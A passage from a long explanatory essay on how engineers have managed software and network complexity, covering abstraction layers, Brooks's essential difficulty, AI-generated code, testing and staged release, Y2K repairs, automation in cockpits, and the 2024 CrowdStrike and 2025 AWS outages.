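The congestion of 1986 was a real limit because it stopped data from getting through, and the controlled tests are strong evidence that Jacobson's repair worked. The growth of routing tables was probably a real limit too, although engineers acted before it could be tested. APNIC notes that the power of computer chips used to double about every 18 months. At that rate, chips become about ten times as powerful in five years, while a table that doubles every ten months becomes 64 times as long. Growth would surely have slowed eventually, but routers might have failed first. Routing-table growth is a better example of an averted disaster than Y2K, if the test is whether people acted because of the danger, since engineers published the expected growth with and without the remedy before most providers had adopted it.

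Metcalfe and the exaflood forecasters misjudged a different kind of limit, total capacity, which companies could buy more of when customers were willing to pay. More capacity would not have fixed the faults in TCP for long, and faster routers alone might not have kept up with the growing routing tables. To solve both problems, engineers had to change the rules that all the networks shared.

Those rules still rely a good deal on voluntary restraint. BGP, the protocol networks use to tell one another which addresses they can reach, doesn't stop a network from adding thousands of unnecessary entries to everyone else's routing tables. On 1 November 2025, the US Department of Agriculture withdrew 3,122 entries for small parts of its network. The next day, 23 entries covered all 3.1 million of its addresses.

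## How do layers of abstraction reduce what a person must understand?

When Jacobson and Karels changed how TCP responds to lost packets, nobody had to rewrite the programs that send email. Those programs pass a message to TCP and don't depend on how TCP delivers it. Most of computing consists of abstraction layers like this one. They reduce how much of the system any one person has to understand, although they don't make the whole system simpler and usually add code to it.

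### Saving a file

The oldest such device is the subroutine, a named piece of program that other pieces can call. The EDSAC, an early computer in Cambridge, England, had a library of subroutines from the start, and Dijkstra ranked the subroutine among the greatest software inventions. High-level languages came next, and let programmers write formulas instead of instructions for one machine's registers. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986), an essay on why software is hard to build, reports that most observers thought these languages made programmers at least five times as productive. Operating systems then took over managing the disks, printers and memory that programs share.

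Suppose someone finishes a letter in a word processor and clicks "Save".

1. The word processor calls a subroutine and gives it the file's name and the text. A programmer wrote this call in a high-level language, and a compiler turned it into machine instructions.
2. The operating system's file system finds the folder, checks that the user may write to it, picks some free blocks of disk space and records which blocks hold the letter.
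3. A driver, a program written for one type of disk, turns the block numbers into commands that the disk accepts.
4. The disk's own electronics choose a physical place for each block and add extra digits, which make it possible to correct small errors later.

If the folder belongs to a cloud service, another program sends the text over the network, and the provider's software selects which of its machines store copies.

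A file system lets people use a disk without understanding how it works. In *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), the software developer Joel Spolsky described it as a way to pretend that spinning magnetic platters are folders within folders. Someone writing a letter has to learn only one command to save it, and the programmer of the word processor has to learn only one call, which will still work on a disk designed ten years later.

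### Keeping the reasoning short

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1969) said he had "a very small head", meaning that a person can check only a few cases one by one before losing track. Computers are useful because they get through far more cases than that, so people can be sure of a program only if its structure lets a short argument cover many cases.

In *Structured programming*, a shorter paper from the same year, Dijkstra counted the steps of reasoning needed to understand a program. He considered a program made of N choices in a row, each of the form "if this condition holds, do one thing, otherwise do another". Working out what one choice achieves takes two steps, one for each branch, so N choices take 2N steps. The reader can then treat each choice as a single action, and needs N more steps to check that the actions together do what they should, for a total of 3N.

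A reader who doesn't summarise the choices in this way has to follow every route through the program. There are two routes after the first choice, four after the second and 2ᴺ after the last of the N choices, and each route takes N steps to follow.

| Choices in the program | Steps with summaries (3N) | Steps without (N × 2ᴺ) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 160 |
| 10 | 30 | 10,240 |
| 20 | 60 | 20,971,520 |

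Abstraction reduces what a person must understand only if they can say briefly what each choice achieves. The routes through the program must also come back together, and a program whose statements can jump to any other statement may have few places where they do. Dijkstra wanted programmers to use only sequences, choices and repetitions, each with one way in and one way out, a discipline he called structured programming.

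Testing could not replace reasoning. Dijkstra's university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-digit binary numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. Somebody therefore had to examine how the circuit worked before anyone could trust it. Dijkstra compared using such a part with using a theorem, which a mathematician can apply without going through the proof. But the proof has to exist, and in the same way, people can ignore how a part works only if someone else has examined it.

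### Why each part must be more reliable than the whole

Dividing a program into parts creates a problem of its own. Suppose that each of N parts is correct with probability p, that mistakes in different parts are independent, and that the whole is correct only if every part is. The probability that the whole is correct is then

P = pᴺ

If a program has 100 parts and each is 99 percent likely to be correct, the chance that the whole program is correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. To raise that chance to 99 percent, each part would have to be 99.99 percent likely to be correct. The early version of OS/360 that Nash described at Garmisch had 1,043 modules. If each had been 99 percent likely to be correct, the chance of all of them being correct would have been about 1 in 36,000.

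Combining the parts into bigger ones doesn't help. Each half of 50 parts has a probability of about 0.61, and multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.37 again.

In this argument, "correct" means without any mistakes. Nearly every large program contains mistakes, but people still find such programs useful because many of the mistakes show up only in rare circumstances. So pᴺ indicates how hard it is to make a large program flawless, but is much less informative about whether the program will be good enough to use.

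Engineers can also build a reliable layer on top of an unreliable one. IP, the layer beneath TCP, sometimes loses packets. If it loses one in 100 at random, a message of 100 packets has a 37 percent chance of arriving complete. If TCP sends each packet up to three times, a packet fails to arrive once in a million, and the message's chance of arriving complete rises to 99.99 percent. Resending works because a second attempt may succeed where the first failed, but a subroutine with a mistake in it will usually give the same wrong answer every time, which is why Dijkstra wanted a proof for each part.

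### Dividing a program so that changes stay small

Programmers already knew how to divide programs into modules when Parnas (1972) wrote *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*. He pointed out that the systems people most often cited as problems were highly modular, and he thought they were divided in the wrong places.

His example was a program that indexes titles. It takes each title, moves the first word to the end, and repeats this until every word has come first. It then prints all the versions in alphabetical order. Brooks's book would appear as "The Mythical Man-Month", "Mythical Man-Month The" and "Man-Month The Mythical", so a reader could look it up under any of its words.

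Most programmers would have made each step of the work a module. One module reads the titles into memory, the next lists their rotated versions, a third sorts the list, a fourth prints it, and a fifth runs the others in order. The middle modules work directly on the same tables in memory, so their programmers must agree on every detail of them.

In Parnas's alternative, only one module stores the titles. Other modules can access the text only by calling that one, for example to get the third character of the second word of line five. Another module provides the rotated versions in the same way. Parnas then examined five design decisions that people might later want to change.

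| Decision that changes | Modules affected if each module is a step | Modules affected in Parnas's version |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the titles in memory | All | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | All | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the rotated titles instead of full copies | Rotation, sorting, output | Rotation |
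| Sorting the whole list in advance | Sorting, output | Sorting |

Parnas called his principle information hiding. The designer starts from the decisions likely to change and gives each one to a single module whose interface reveals as little as possible about it. He noted that the two versions could be identical once assembled into running code, in which case the whole benefit goes to the people who write, read and alter the program.

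This was a small demonstration, using an index program that a good programmer could have written in a week or two. Parnas admitted that he was judging subjectively when he called the second version easier to understand. Information hiding also requires guessing which decisions will change. Parnas thought he had made a mistake himself, because his rotation module was specified to deliver the titles in a particular order, which ruled out a version that produced them already sorted.

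Opinions differ on how much modules help as programs grow. *Agentic Software* (2026), a paper about AI agents, argues that modules reduce what a person must understand but don't change how fast it grows. The paper counts the possible patterns of interaction among parts. Each pair of parts either interacts or doesn't, so n parts have 2 to the power n(n − 1)/2 possible patterns, or about 35 trillion for ten parts.

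It seems too pessimistic to assume that the burden of understanding a program grows with the number of possible pairs of parts if its modules hide their details well. If each part interacts with only four others regardless of the program's size, 100 parts have 200 interacting pairs and 1,000 parts have 2,000. The burden grows in proportion to the program, while the number of possible pairs grows about a hundredfold. Dijkstra argued in 1972 that the effort of understanding a program need not grow faster than its length, though he had conceded in 1969 that he had no experimental evidence about really large programs. The pessimistic view is more convincing where parts can affect one another in ways not described in their interfaces.

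### When a layer leaks

Spolsky's law is that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky", meaning that what happens inside a layer sometimes affects people who should be able to ignore it.

One of his cases involves two layers. Administrators can keep users' home folders on another machine and connect to it through NFS, which makes remote files look like local ones. Users can forward incoming email to another address by putting the instruction in a file named ".forward" in their home folder. Each arrangement works well by itself. But if the storage machine goes down while email is arriving, the mail program can't find the ".forward" file, so it doesn't forward the messages, and a few of them are lost.

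To explain the lost messages, a person has to know both that the storage machine can make a file seem to vanish and that the mail program treats a missing file as if the user had given no instructions. An email specialist would find only that the user's instructions were correct, and a storage specialist would find only a short outage that was already over.

A layer can also leak when its answers are right. In the database language SQL, a programmer describes the data wanted, and the database determines how to find it. Spolsky reported that some databases were dramatically faster if a query specified that a = b, b = c and a = c than if it specified only the first two conditions, even though the third follows from them. A specification that covers only the result doesn't explain the delay, so the programmer has to investigate how the database carried out the search.

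*Abstractions and implicit preconditions* (2020), a blog post that builds on Spolsky's essay, explains why leaks take people by surprise. A layer works only under certain conditions, such as the network being up. Its users often don't know these conditions, since the layer was meant to spare them the details.

Spolsky concluded that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning". During his first internship at Microsoft, he could learn what he needed from one thin book on the C language. By 2002 he needed eleven other technologies as well, and still had to know what was in the book. The comparison is a little unfair because he was building a more ambitious program by then, and he accepted that the new layers had made such programs possible. He also said that tracking down a leak could take two weeks. A programmer who loses two weeks a year to leaks still gains time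 if the layers save more than that over the rest of the year. But someone who understands the lower layer has to track down the leak, often in the middle of a failure.

### The difficulty that layers leave behind

Even a layer that never leaked would remove only some of the work. Brooks distinguished accidental difficulty, which comes from programmers' tools and machines, such as an awkward language or a long wait for results, from essential difficulty, which belongs to the problem itself. In a payroll program, for example, a better language can spare the programmer from managing memory, but somebody still has to decide what to pay an employee who changes jobs mid-month. Brooks noted that much of this essential complexity is arbitrary, because software has to fit human institutions and other systems that different people designed.

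If a fraction a of the work is accidental, a tool that removes all of it multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − a). A tenfold gain therefore requires nine tenths of the work to be accidental. If high-level languages really brought a fivefold gain, at least four fifths of the work must have been accidental before they arrived. Brooks believed that the conceptual part already took most of the time, in which case even perfect tools could not double productivity. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade, though he thought many developments together should.

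He also warned that because the complexity of software is essential, a description that leaves out the complexity often leaves out the essence. This is in tension with Dijkstra's hopes for abstraction, but both men can be right because they were concerned with different people. A programmer can call a subroutine for calculating tax without knowing the tax rules, but whoever writes the subroutine has to understand them.

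The programmer Dan Luu rejects Brooks's limit in *Against essential and accidental complexity*, an essay from about 2020. He says accidental difficulty has dominated every non-trivial problem he has worked on. He argues that Brooks could judge only the problems people attempted in 1986, which excluded those with too much accidental difficulty. One of Luu's own tasks was a query that used about a year of processor time and finished in minutes, which would have been absurd in 1986. He also describes the development of Windows 2000, where 1,400 developers could merge only about 100 changes on a good day, largely because their merging tools were poor.

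This is good evidence against the idea that only a doubling was left, but weaker evidence against what Brooks predicted, because Luu adds up the gains from many tools over more than thirty years. His examples also suggest that accidental difficulty doesn't run out, because new layers add some of their own as they remove the old. He has to remember more than a hundred details for each of the two programs he uses for queries and charts, and neither existed in 1986.

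### Brooks's argument now that AI writes code

Several recent publications apply Brooks's distinction to code written by AI. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) argues that AI removes accidental difficulty but not essential difficulty, so people spend less effort writing code and more understanding and checking it. It adds that fluent answers can lead developers to overestimate how much a model has understood. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) similarly treats generated code as a candidate that someone must still review and maintain for years. According to The Next Web's *Complexity is the ceiling*, understanding a system and changing it without breaking it has not become any easier.

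In *Let's talk about LLMs* (2026), web developer James Bennett doubts that AI can raise productivity tenfold. He cites a guideline from *The Mythical Man-Month* that coding takes only a sixth of the time spent on a software task. If AI did the coding instantly, the task would still take five-sixths as long, so productivity would rise by only 20 percent. He also cites figures for 2026 from CircleCI, which runs automated tests on its customers' code. Only 70.8 percent of attempts to merge changes into the main version of a program succeeded, the lowest share in over five years.

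But Brooks's guideline gave half the schedule to testing, and AI can write and run tests too. If it did all the coding and testing, the factor would be 3. If it did the design as well, the formula would set no useful limit, because Brooks's argument assumes a tool that only helps people express what they have already decided. An AI agent that carries out a whole task makes many of the decisions itself. People can't hand over all of these decisions, because only customers can say whether they are getting what they want. Brooks thought customers couldn't specify this fully until they had tried a working version, and AI reduces the work of building one for them to try.

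Casado and Nagaraj (2026), in *The 50-year-old law that governed every software company just broke*, go further and say that AI has repealed Brooks's law, meaning his argument about the effort of coordinating extra workers, not the one about essential difficulty. In their internal data, larger AI companies earn nearly three times as much revenue per employee as other software and technology companies. However, Casado is a partner in a venture capital firm, and revenue is a poor measure of how hard software is to build. They attribute the change to the way developers improve AI models, by adding data and computing power instead of having large teams build many subsystems. That reduces the need for coordination, but it also leaves no modules like Parnas's for a person to study one at a time.

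In the conference talk *Complexity and Creativity in Software Engineering*, Phillip Mortimer (2026) describes all code as now "write-only" and recommends detailed tests in place of line-by-line review, so that people would stop reading most code. The generated code would then be one more layer, which people would use by stating what they want and testing what they get. Dijkstra's multiplier is a problem for this approach because tests can cover only a tiny fraction of what a program may have to do. If nobody has looked inside the program, there is little reason to be confident about the rest.

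### What the user of a layer relies on

Dijkstra thought of the boundary between two layers as the manual for a machine. The lower layers provide the machine, and the program above uses it. A programmer can prove the upper program correct without knowing how the lower layers work, as long as the machine does what the manual says. The user of a layer therefore needs an adequate specification and a layer that meets it.

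Dijkstra once got a specification wrong himself. When his group implemented the language Algol 60, they made the test "x = y" succeed even if the two numbers differed slightly in the last digit, to allow for rounding. With three decimal places, 1.001 would then equal 1.002, and 1.002 would equal 1.003, but 1.001 would not equal 1.003. Programmers could no longer conclude from a = b and b = c that a = c, which made the test almost useless, and the group soon changed it. Brooks pointed out that even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and he considered arriving at a complete and consistent specification the hardest part of the work.

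Relying on a layer to meet its specification also means assuming that it behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. A few thousand test multiplications are evidence about the other 18 quadrillion only if the circuit works the same way after the test as during it. This is usually a safe assumption for multipliers and file systems. Some faults come and go with heat or heavy use, which makes them hard to track down, but they don't depend on whether an engineer is watching. If a part could recognise a test and behave differently during it, passing any number of tests would be little evidence of what it does the rest of the time.

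## What did tools and institutions add?

Few programmers prove their programs correct, and most large programs are too long for anyone to read in full. People keep these programs working with tools that show when a change has broken something and let them undo it. Institutions have helped with problems that no single company could fix.

### Changing a program nobody fully understands

An automated test is a short program that runs part of a larger one and compares the result with the right answer. A payroll test might check that 40 hours at $20 an hour comes to $800. Programmers rerun these tests, often by the thousand, whenever someone changes the code. The tests can't show that a program has no bugs, as Dijkstra pointed out, but they are good at catching changes that break working code.

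Version control records every change to a program and can restore any earlier version. It also helps programmers find faults. Suppose a program worked a month ago and fails now, and one of the 1,000 changes since then caused the failure. Testing the version halfway through shows which half contains the bad change. Repeatedly halving the remaining changes finds the bad one in about ten tests, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Programmers don't have to understand the other 999 changes to find it.

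Staged release limits the damage from faults that the tests miss. A company gives the new version to a small share of its servers or users, and monitoring programs compare their errors with those on the old version. If something looks wrong, the company goes back to the old version. This works best for common faults. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book about how it runs its services, gives the example of a service that gets 2.5 million requests a day and may fail 250 of them. If 1 percent of requests go to a new version, it handles 25,000 a day and normally fails two or three. A fault that breaks one request in a hundred would add 250 failures a day, which would be obvious within an hour, but a fault that breaks one in 10,000 would add only two or three, which could easily be chance.

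Rolling back also restores only the program. It doesn't bring back data that the faulty version has overwritten, or recall emails it has sent.

### Forty-three minutes a month

Developers want to release new features, while operators want to avoid outages, and about 70 percent of Google's outages come from changes to a working system, according to another chapter of the same book. Google settles the argument with an error budget. If A is the target availability and T is the length of the period, the service may be down for

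(1 − A) × T

A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a target of 99.9 percent allows about 43 minutes of downtime.

| Target availability | Downtime allowed in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds |

Developers can release new versions until outages use up the budget. Releases then stop while the team works on reliability. At the strictest target in the table, an engineer would barely have time to read the alert, so software has to make the repair.

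A speaker in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives* calls 100 percent "the wrong reliability target for pretty much everything". Google reasons that each improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the last, and that someone whose phone works 99 percent of the time won't notice whether a service is 99.99 or 99.999 percent reliable. For a service that earns $1 million, going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent is worth only about $900.

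This reasoning suits a search engine, whose failures are mostly small and easy to count. It is less useful when one failure could kill people. It also works badly when nobody can tell that an answer is wrong, because a simple monitoring program will count a wrong answer that arrives on time as a success.

### Evidence that the practices work

Google's chapter describes error budgets without measuring their benefits. The evidence for testing is better. In 2008 Nachiappan Nagappan and colleagues compared four teams at Microsoft and IBM that wrote tests before code against similar teams that didn't. The four teams' products had 40 to 90 percent fewer defects for their size before release, and the teams estimated that development took 15 to 35 percent longer. Nobody assigned the teams at random, so some of the difference may be due to better programmers.

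In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Ding Yuan and colleagues at the University of Toronto studied 198 failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. They found that a test of a single part could reproduce 77 percent of the failures. Of the 48 most serious, 92 percent began with a minor error that the program had detected but handled badly. The title is a little optimistic, because it is easier to write a test for a failure that has already happened. But programmers had clearly neglected the code that deals with errors.

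People who favour frequent small releases often cite the DORA surveys of software teams. In the 2019 survey, the best group released software 208 times as often as the worst, and its releases were a seventh as likely to cause a failure. Big differences were expected, because the researchers had sorted respondents into groups using these same measures, which respondents reported themselves. The survey is more useful for showing that teams that released often also tended to have fewer failures per release.

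### Three hundred sine routines

Programmers can also avoid work by using code that someone else has written and tested. At Garmisch, Douglas McIlroy of Bell Labs complained that people starting on a compiler asked what table mechanism to build instead of which existing one to use. His laboratory had about 100 general-purpose computers from a dozen manufacturers, and people had to write much the same supporting software for each.

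*Mass Produced Software Components* (McIlroy, 1969) proposed an industry that would sell standard software parts from a catalogue. One example was a routine for calculating sines. Customers might want any of 10 levels of precision, 2 kinds of arithmetic, 5 ranges of input and 3 degrees of error checking, which makes 300 versions. The supplier would generate them from a few adjustable models, so that no customer had to accept a slower or larger routine than they needed.

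McIlroy later put his ideas into practice in his work on the Unix operating system, according to The Register (2008). Programmers now get most of their components from package registries. The npm registry for JavaScript has more than three million packages, and PyPI, for Python, has more than 600,000. One command downloads a package and all the others it depends on, much as McIlroy hoped when he suggested distribution "by communication link".

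In other ways the registries are unlike McIlroy's plan. Most programmers use whichever sine routine comes with their language, because computers are now so fast that a little unneeded generality rarely matters. McIlroy expected the industry to need government money at first, and he dismissed groups of users who shared their programs. But most packages are free, anyone can publish one, and the registries don't promise that it works. In 2019 Markus Zimmermann and colleagues found that installing an average npm package meant implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. McIlroy wanted customers to be able to treat components safely as black boxes, and programmers do treat packages that way, but often without knowing whether it is safe.

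### Institutions that followed trouble

The Internet Engineering Task Force first met in January 1986, when 21 researchers gathered to work on the rules that different organisations' networks needed to share. It can't force anyone to follow its standards. For many years, a standard could advance only if at least two independently written programs had used it to work together, which helped show whether the specification was clear. NANOG, the network operators' group, began in 1994, as the US government was preparing to close the internet's main research network and leave commercial providers to run the service. Engineers at rival companies needed somewhere to discuss shared faults because there was no central operator.

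The first computer emergency response team was set up in response to a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released it on 2 November 1988. It kept reinfecting the same machines until they were too overloaded to do other work. The usual estimate is that it reached 6,000 of the internet's 60,000 computers, though this was largely a guess. Programmers at Berkeley and MIT worked out how to stop it within about a day, but many sites had disconnected themselves and couldn't receive the instructions. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency set up a team at Carnegie Mellon University that people could contact in an emergency. Another worm in 1989 showed that response teams needed to coordinate with one another, and in 1990 they formed an association, FIRST, which now has more than 700 member teams.

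By the late 1990s, security companies each had their own names for the same flaws. An administrator who used two scanning programs couldn't easily tell whether the programs had found two flaws or the same one twice. In 1999 MITRE, a non-profit organisation, began publishing a common numbered list, known as CVE, with 321 entries. In 2024 the list gained about 40,000, or roughly 110 a day. No administrator could read them all, but a program can compare the list with the software a company has installed. The list doesn't fix the flaws, and it depends heavily on one sponsor, the US government, which renewed MITRE's contract only at the last moment in April 2025.

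### A billion flight hours

Aviation regulators expect any failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Testing one computer for that long would take about 114,000 years. So when airliners began to depend on software, around 1980, the industry wrote a standard, DO-178, that covers how developers produce the software as well as how it performs.

The current version, DO-178C, has 71 objectives for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, and someone other than the developer must verify 30 of them. Developers have to link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. A decision with ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but 11 well-chosen tests are usually enough.

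Consultants commonly estimate that certification adds 25 to 40 percent to the cost of a well-run project, and much more if the company is inexperienced. The safety record suggests that certification is worth the money, since very few airliner accidents have involved code that departed from its requirements. It gives less protection when the requirements are wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the software followed its specification, which let it push the nose down repeatedly in response to a single faulty sensor.

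### Repairing the year 2000 fault

The year 2000 problem led to the largest coordinated repair in the history of computing. Martyn Thomas, who ran Deloitte's international Y2K services, describes several faults besides two-digit years in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). Many personal computers stored the century separately and did not update it. Some programs used the year 99 to mark the end of a file. Others left out 29 February 2000 because their programmers knew that years divisible by 100 are not leap years but did not know the exception for years divisible by 400. The repairs would have been much easier if each program had kept its dates in one module, as Parnas's principle of information hiding recommends.

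Companies could replace a program, expand its years to four digits, or use a cheaper method called windowing. With windowing, a program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. That window would have stopped working in 2020. Companies that exchanged data also had to agree on the same window.

IT departments also had to find the right version of each program. Thomas met 60 IT directors from one large British group, and none was confident that they could rebuild their department's key systems without introducing errors. Programmers had often made corrections in private copies and then left the company, a problem that proper version control would have prevented.

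Institutions helped get managers to act. By 1997 most audit firms had told their clients that they could not approve the accounts without evidence that important systems would keep working. A US law of 1998 limited companies' liability for honest statements about their readiness for the year 2000, so that they could share what they had learned. The United Nations held a meeting in December 1998 with delegates from about 120 countries, and another the following June with delegates from more than 170.

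Some of the forecasts were badly wrong. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips, the processors inside equipment such as lifts and pumps, would fail. By late 1999, analysis of tests had cut the estimate to 0.001 percent, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 10 percent used dates and 4 percent of those, about three controllers, had a fault. Even three faults could be expensive, because Kraft would have had to stop a production line if it couldn't be sure the food was properly cooked.

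Official forecasts for the United States were less alarming and more accurate. Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* reports that in early 1999 the committee expected "a bump in the road" at home and the worst trouble abroad. That November, the U.S. Department of Commerce judged energy, finance, telecommunications and transport to be among the best prepared sectors.

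The Commerce Department estimated that the United States spent about $100 billion, though other estimates went as high as $225 billion. Estimates of worldwide spending ranged from about $300 billion to $500 billion.

Hundreds of failures still occurred, most of them trivial. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a mistake in its own repair. In the most serious case Thomas describes, a laboratory program in British hospitals miscalculated women's ages. More than 150 pregnant women received wrong results, and women at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told they needed no further tests.

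The official record supports Senator Bennett's remark that people abroad kept quiet about their problems. His committee noted that 32 countries had declared no incidents to the international centre coordinating the work, though reliable news services had reported many there.

### Would it have been enough to wait?

In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. He thinks organisations should have repaired a few critical systems in advance and fixed the rest when they failed, as they do with other bugs. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, yet Italy came through about as well as Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion.

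Quiggin also argues that the evidence was available beforehand. Many organisations started their 2000 financial year during 1999, so some failures should have appeared early. The consultancy Gartner expected 35 percent of failures to occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system had reportedly failed in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was zero critical failures, even without more repairs. He attributes the overspending to incentives, because a manager who recommended waiting would be blamed if anything broke, but nobody would be blamed for spending too much.

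His account of the incentives is convincing, but the argument from 1999 is weaker. Most companies had aimed to finish their repairs by December 1998, so many of the systems that worked in 1999 had already been fixed.

The example of Italy is also unclear, because Italy did spend a substantial amount. Thomas cites figures for 1999 that come to $97 per telephone line in Italy and $195 in the United States. The gap in total spending was probably much wider, because American companies had started years earlier. Besides the borrowed patches and tools that helped late starters, the Senate committee pointed to multinational companies that had repaired the systems in their foreign branches and to organisations that had set their clocks back.

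Quiggin replies that borrowing tools from other countries would not have helped much if people really had to check every device, and that if it did help, Australia should have borrowed them too. The first point is a good argument against the fears about embedded chips. The second is limited, because not every country can wait for another to develop the tools.

Fixing failures as they occur also depends on somebody noticing them. The hospital laboratory's program kept running and produced believable results, and the error was discovered only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome. Quiggin made an exception for a few critical systems that had to run continuously, but an exception for systems whose mistakes were hard to see would have been just as important.

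The research company IDC estimated that Y2K hype had cost $70 billion worldwide, as Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald. That is about 22 percent of IDC's estimate of total spending. The chairman of New Zealand's Y2K commission thought the $70 billion figure was too high, because IDC had based it on countries such as Russia and Vietnam that relied less on computers. Repairing business and government records before the deadline was probably worthwhile, but much of the checking of lifts, pumps and fax machines was probably unnecessary.

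### The work that automation leaves behind

Tools that take over routine work can make the remaining work harder. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made this argument about industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. By then something unusual has gone wrong, so the job calls for more skill than normal, but the operator has had little recent practice.

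Bainbridge also cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator may have no good way to judge those decisions. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need help, may require the most spending on training.

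Airline pilots provide a good test of this argument. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off various automatic systems. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well. During arrivals they strayed off course once in 48 attempts when flying entirely by hand, and never on autopilot. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. None of them had been practising the older method of navigation. They were also thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time on autopilot, compared with 7 percent when flying by hand.

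*Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a less reassuring result for physical skills. In a test of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew a manual approach less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. The two studies may not conflict, because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as being more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, while the later study measured how far pilots deviated from the ideal path.

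Bainbridge's worst case has happened. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots flew the aircraft into a stall and didn't realise it had stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board.

But flying became far safer over the decades in which cockpits became more automated. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres of MIT calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Better engines, weather forecasts and training account for some of this, so these figures don't measure how much automation contributed. Still, it seems unlikely that the loss of skill has outweighed all the gains.

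In *The "problem" of automation* (1990), Donald Norman, the psychologist who criticised the personal computer, thought the trouble was poor feedback rather than too much automation. He wanted automatic systems to keep operators continually informed. Continual feedback would help with what Bainbridge called camouflage, in which an automatic system compensates for a growing fault until it no longer can, and the operator finds out only then. It would do less for an operator who has the right information but has forgotten how to use it.

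Airlines deal with that problem mainly through regular simulator training, and in 2013 the US aviation regulator urged them to let pilots fly by hand more often. Netflix gives its engineers practice with a program called Chaos Monkey, which switches off its servers at random, usually during working hours. These exercises are most useful for failures that somebody has thought of. As Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators also need practice in working out what is wrong when the instructions don't cover it.

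## Which complexity was never brought under control, and what does the record prove?

Large one-off projects still run far over budget, as they did in 1968, and systems that have worked well for years still fail suddenly. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a small file that crashed about 8.5 million of them, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

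### Twenty values instead of twenty-one

CrowdStrike's program looks for signs of an attack by comparing activity on a computer with patterns in files that the company updates often. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company introduced a new type of pattern that February with 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

The mismatch went unnoticed for five months because the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, in all 12 automated test cases and in the first patterns sent to customers. The program therefore never tried to read the missing value. One of the patterns sent on 19 July required a particular value in that field, so the program read past the end of its list. Because the program ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

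Other safeguards missed the fault. A checking program examined the new file before its release, but it also assumed that 21 values would arrive. Microsoft's certification tests check each new version of CrowdStrike's program with the pattern files that exist at the time, so they could not include a file written later.

CrowdStrike sent a corrected file in a little over an hour, but computers that crashed whenever they started could not download it. IT staff had to start each one in a special mode and delete the bad file by hand, often after looking up a recovery key for its encrypted disk, according to *Post-mortem · Deploy / operator error*, an unsigned case study. About 99 percent of the computers were back online ten days later. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages, but it did not do so then. If it had sent this one to 1 percent of the 8.5 million computers first, about 85,000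 would have crashed.

### An empty address record

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, on 19 and 20 October 2025 was harder to understand. It disrupted Snapchat, Signal and several British banks, among many others. It began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. One program regularly drew up plans for dividing DynamoDB's traffic among machines, and three copies of a second program applied the plans to the internet's address directory. AWS ran three copies so that the work would continue if one failed, but two of them interfered with each other, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

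1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, but then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the planning program produced many newer plans, and another copy applied the latest.
3. The delayed copy, whose check was now out of date, replaced the latest plan with its own old one.
4. The other copy then deleted all very old plans, including the one that had just come into force. This left the database's address record empty.

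The automation could not recover from this state, so people repaired the record by hand. They found the cause within an hour and restored the record in less than three.

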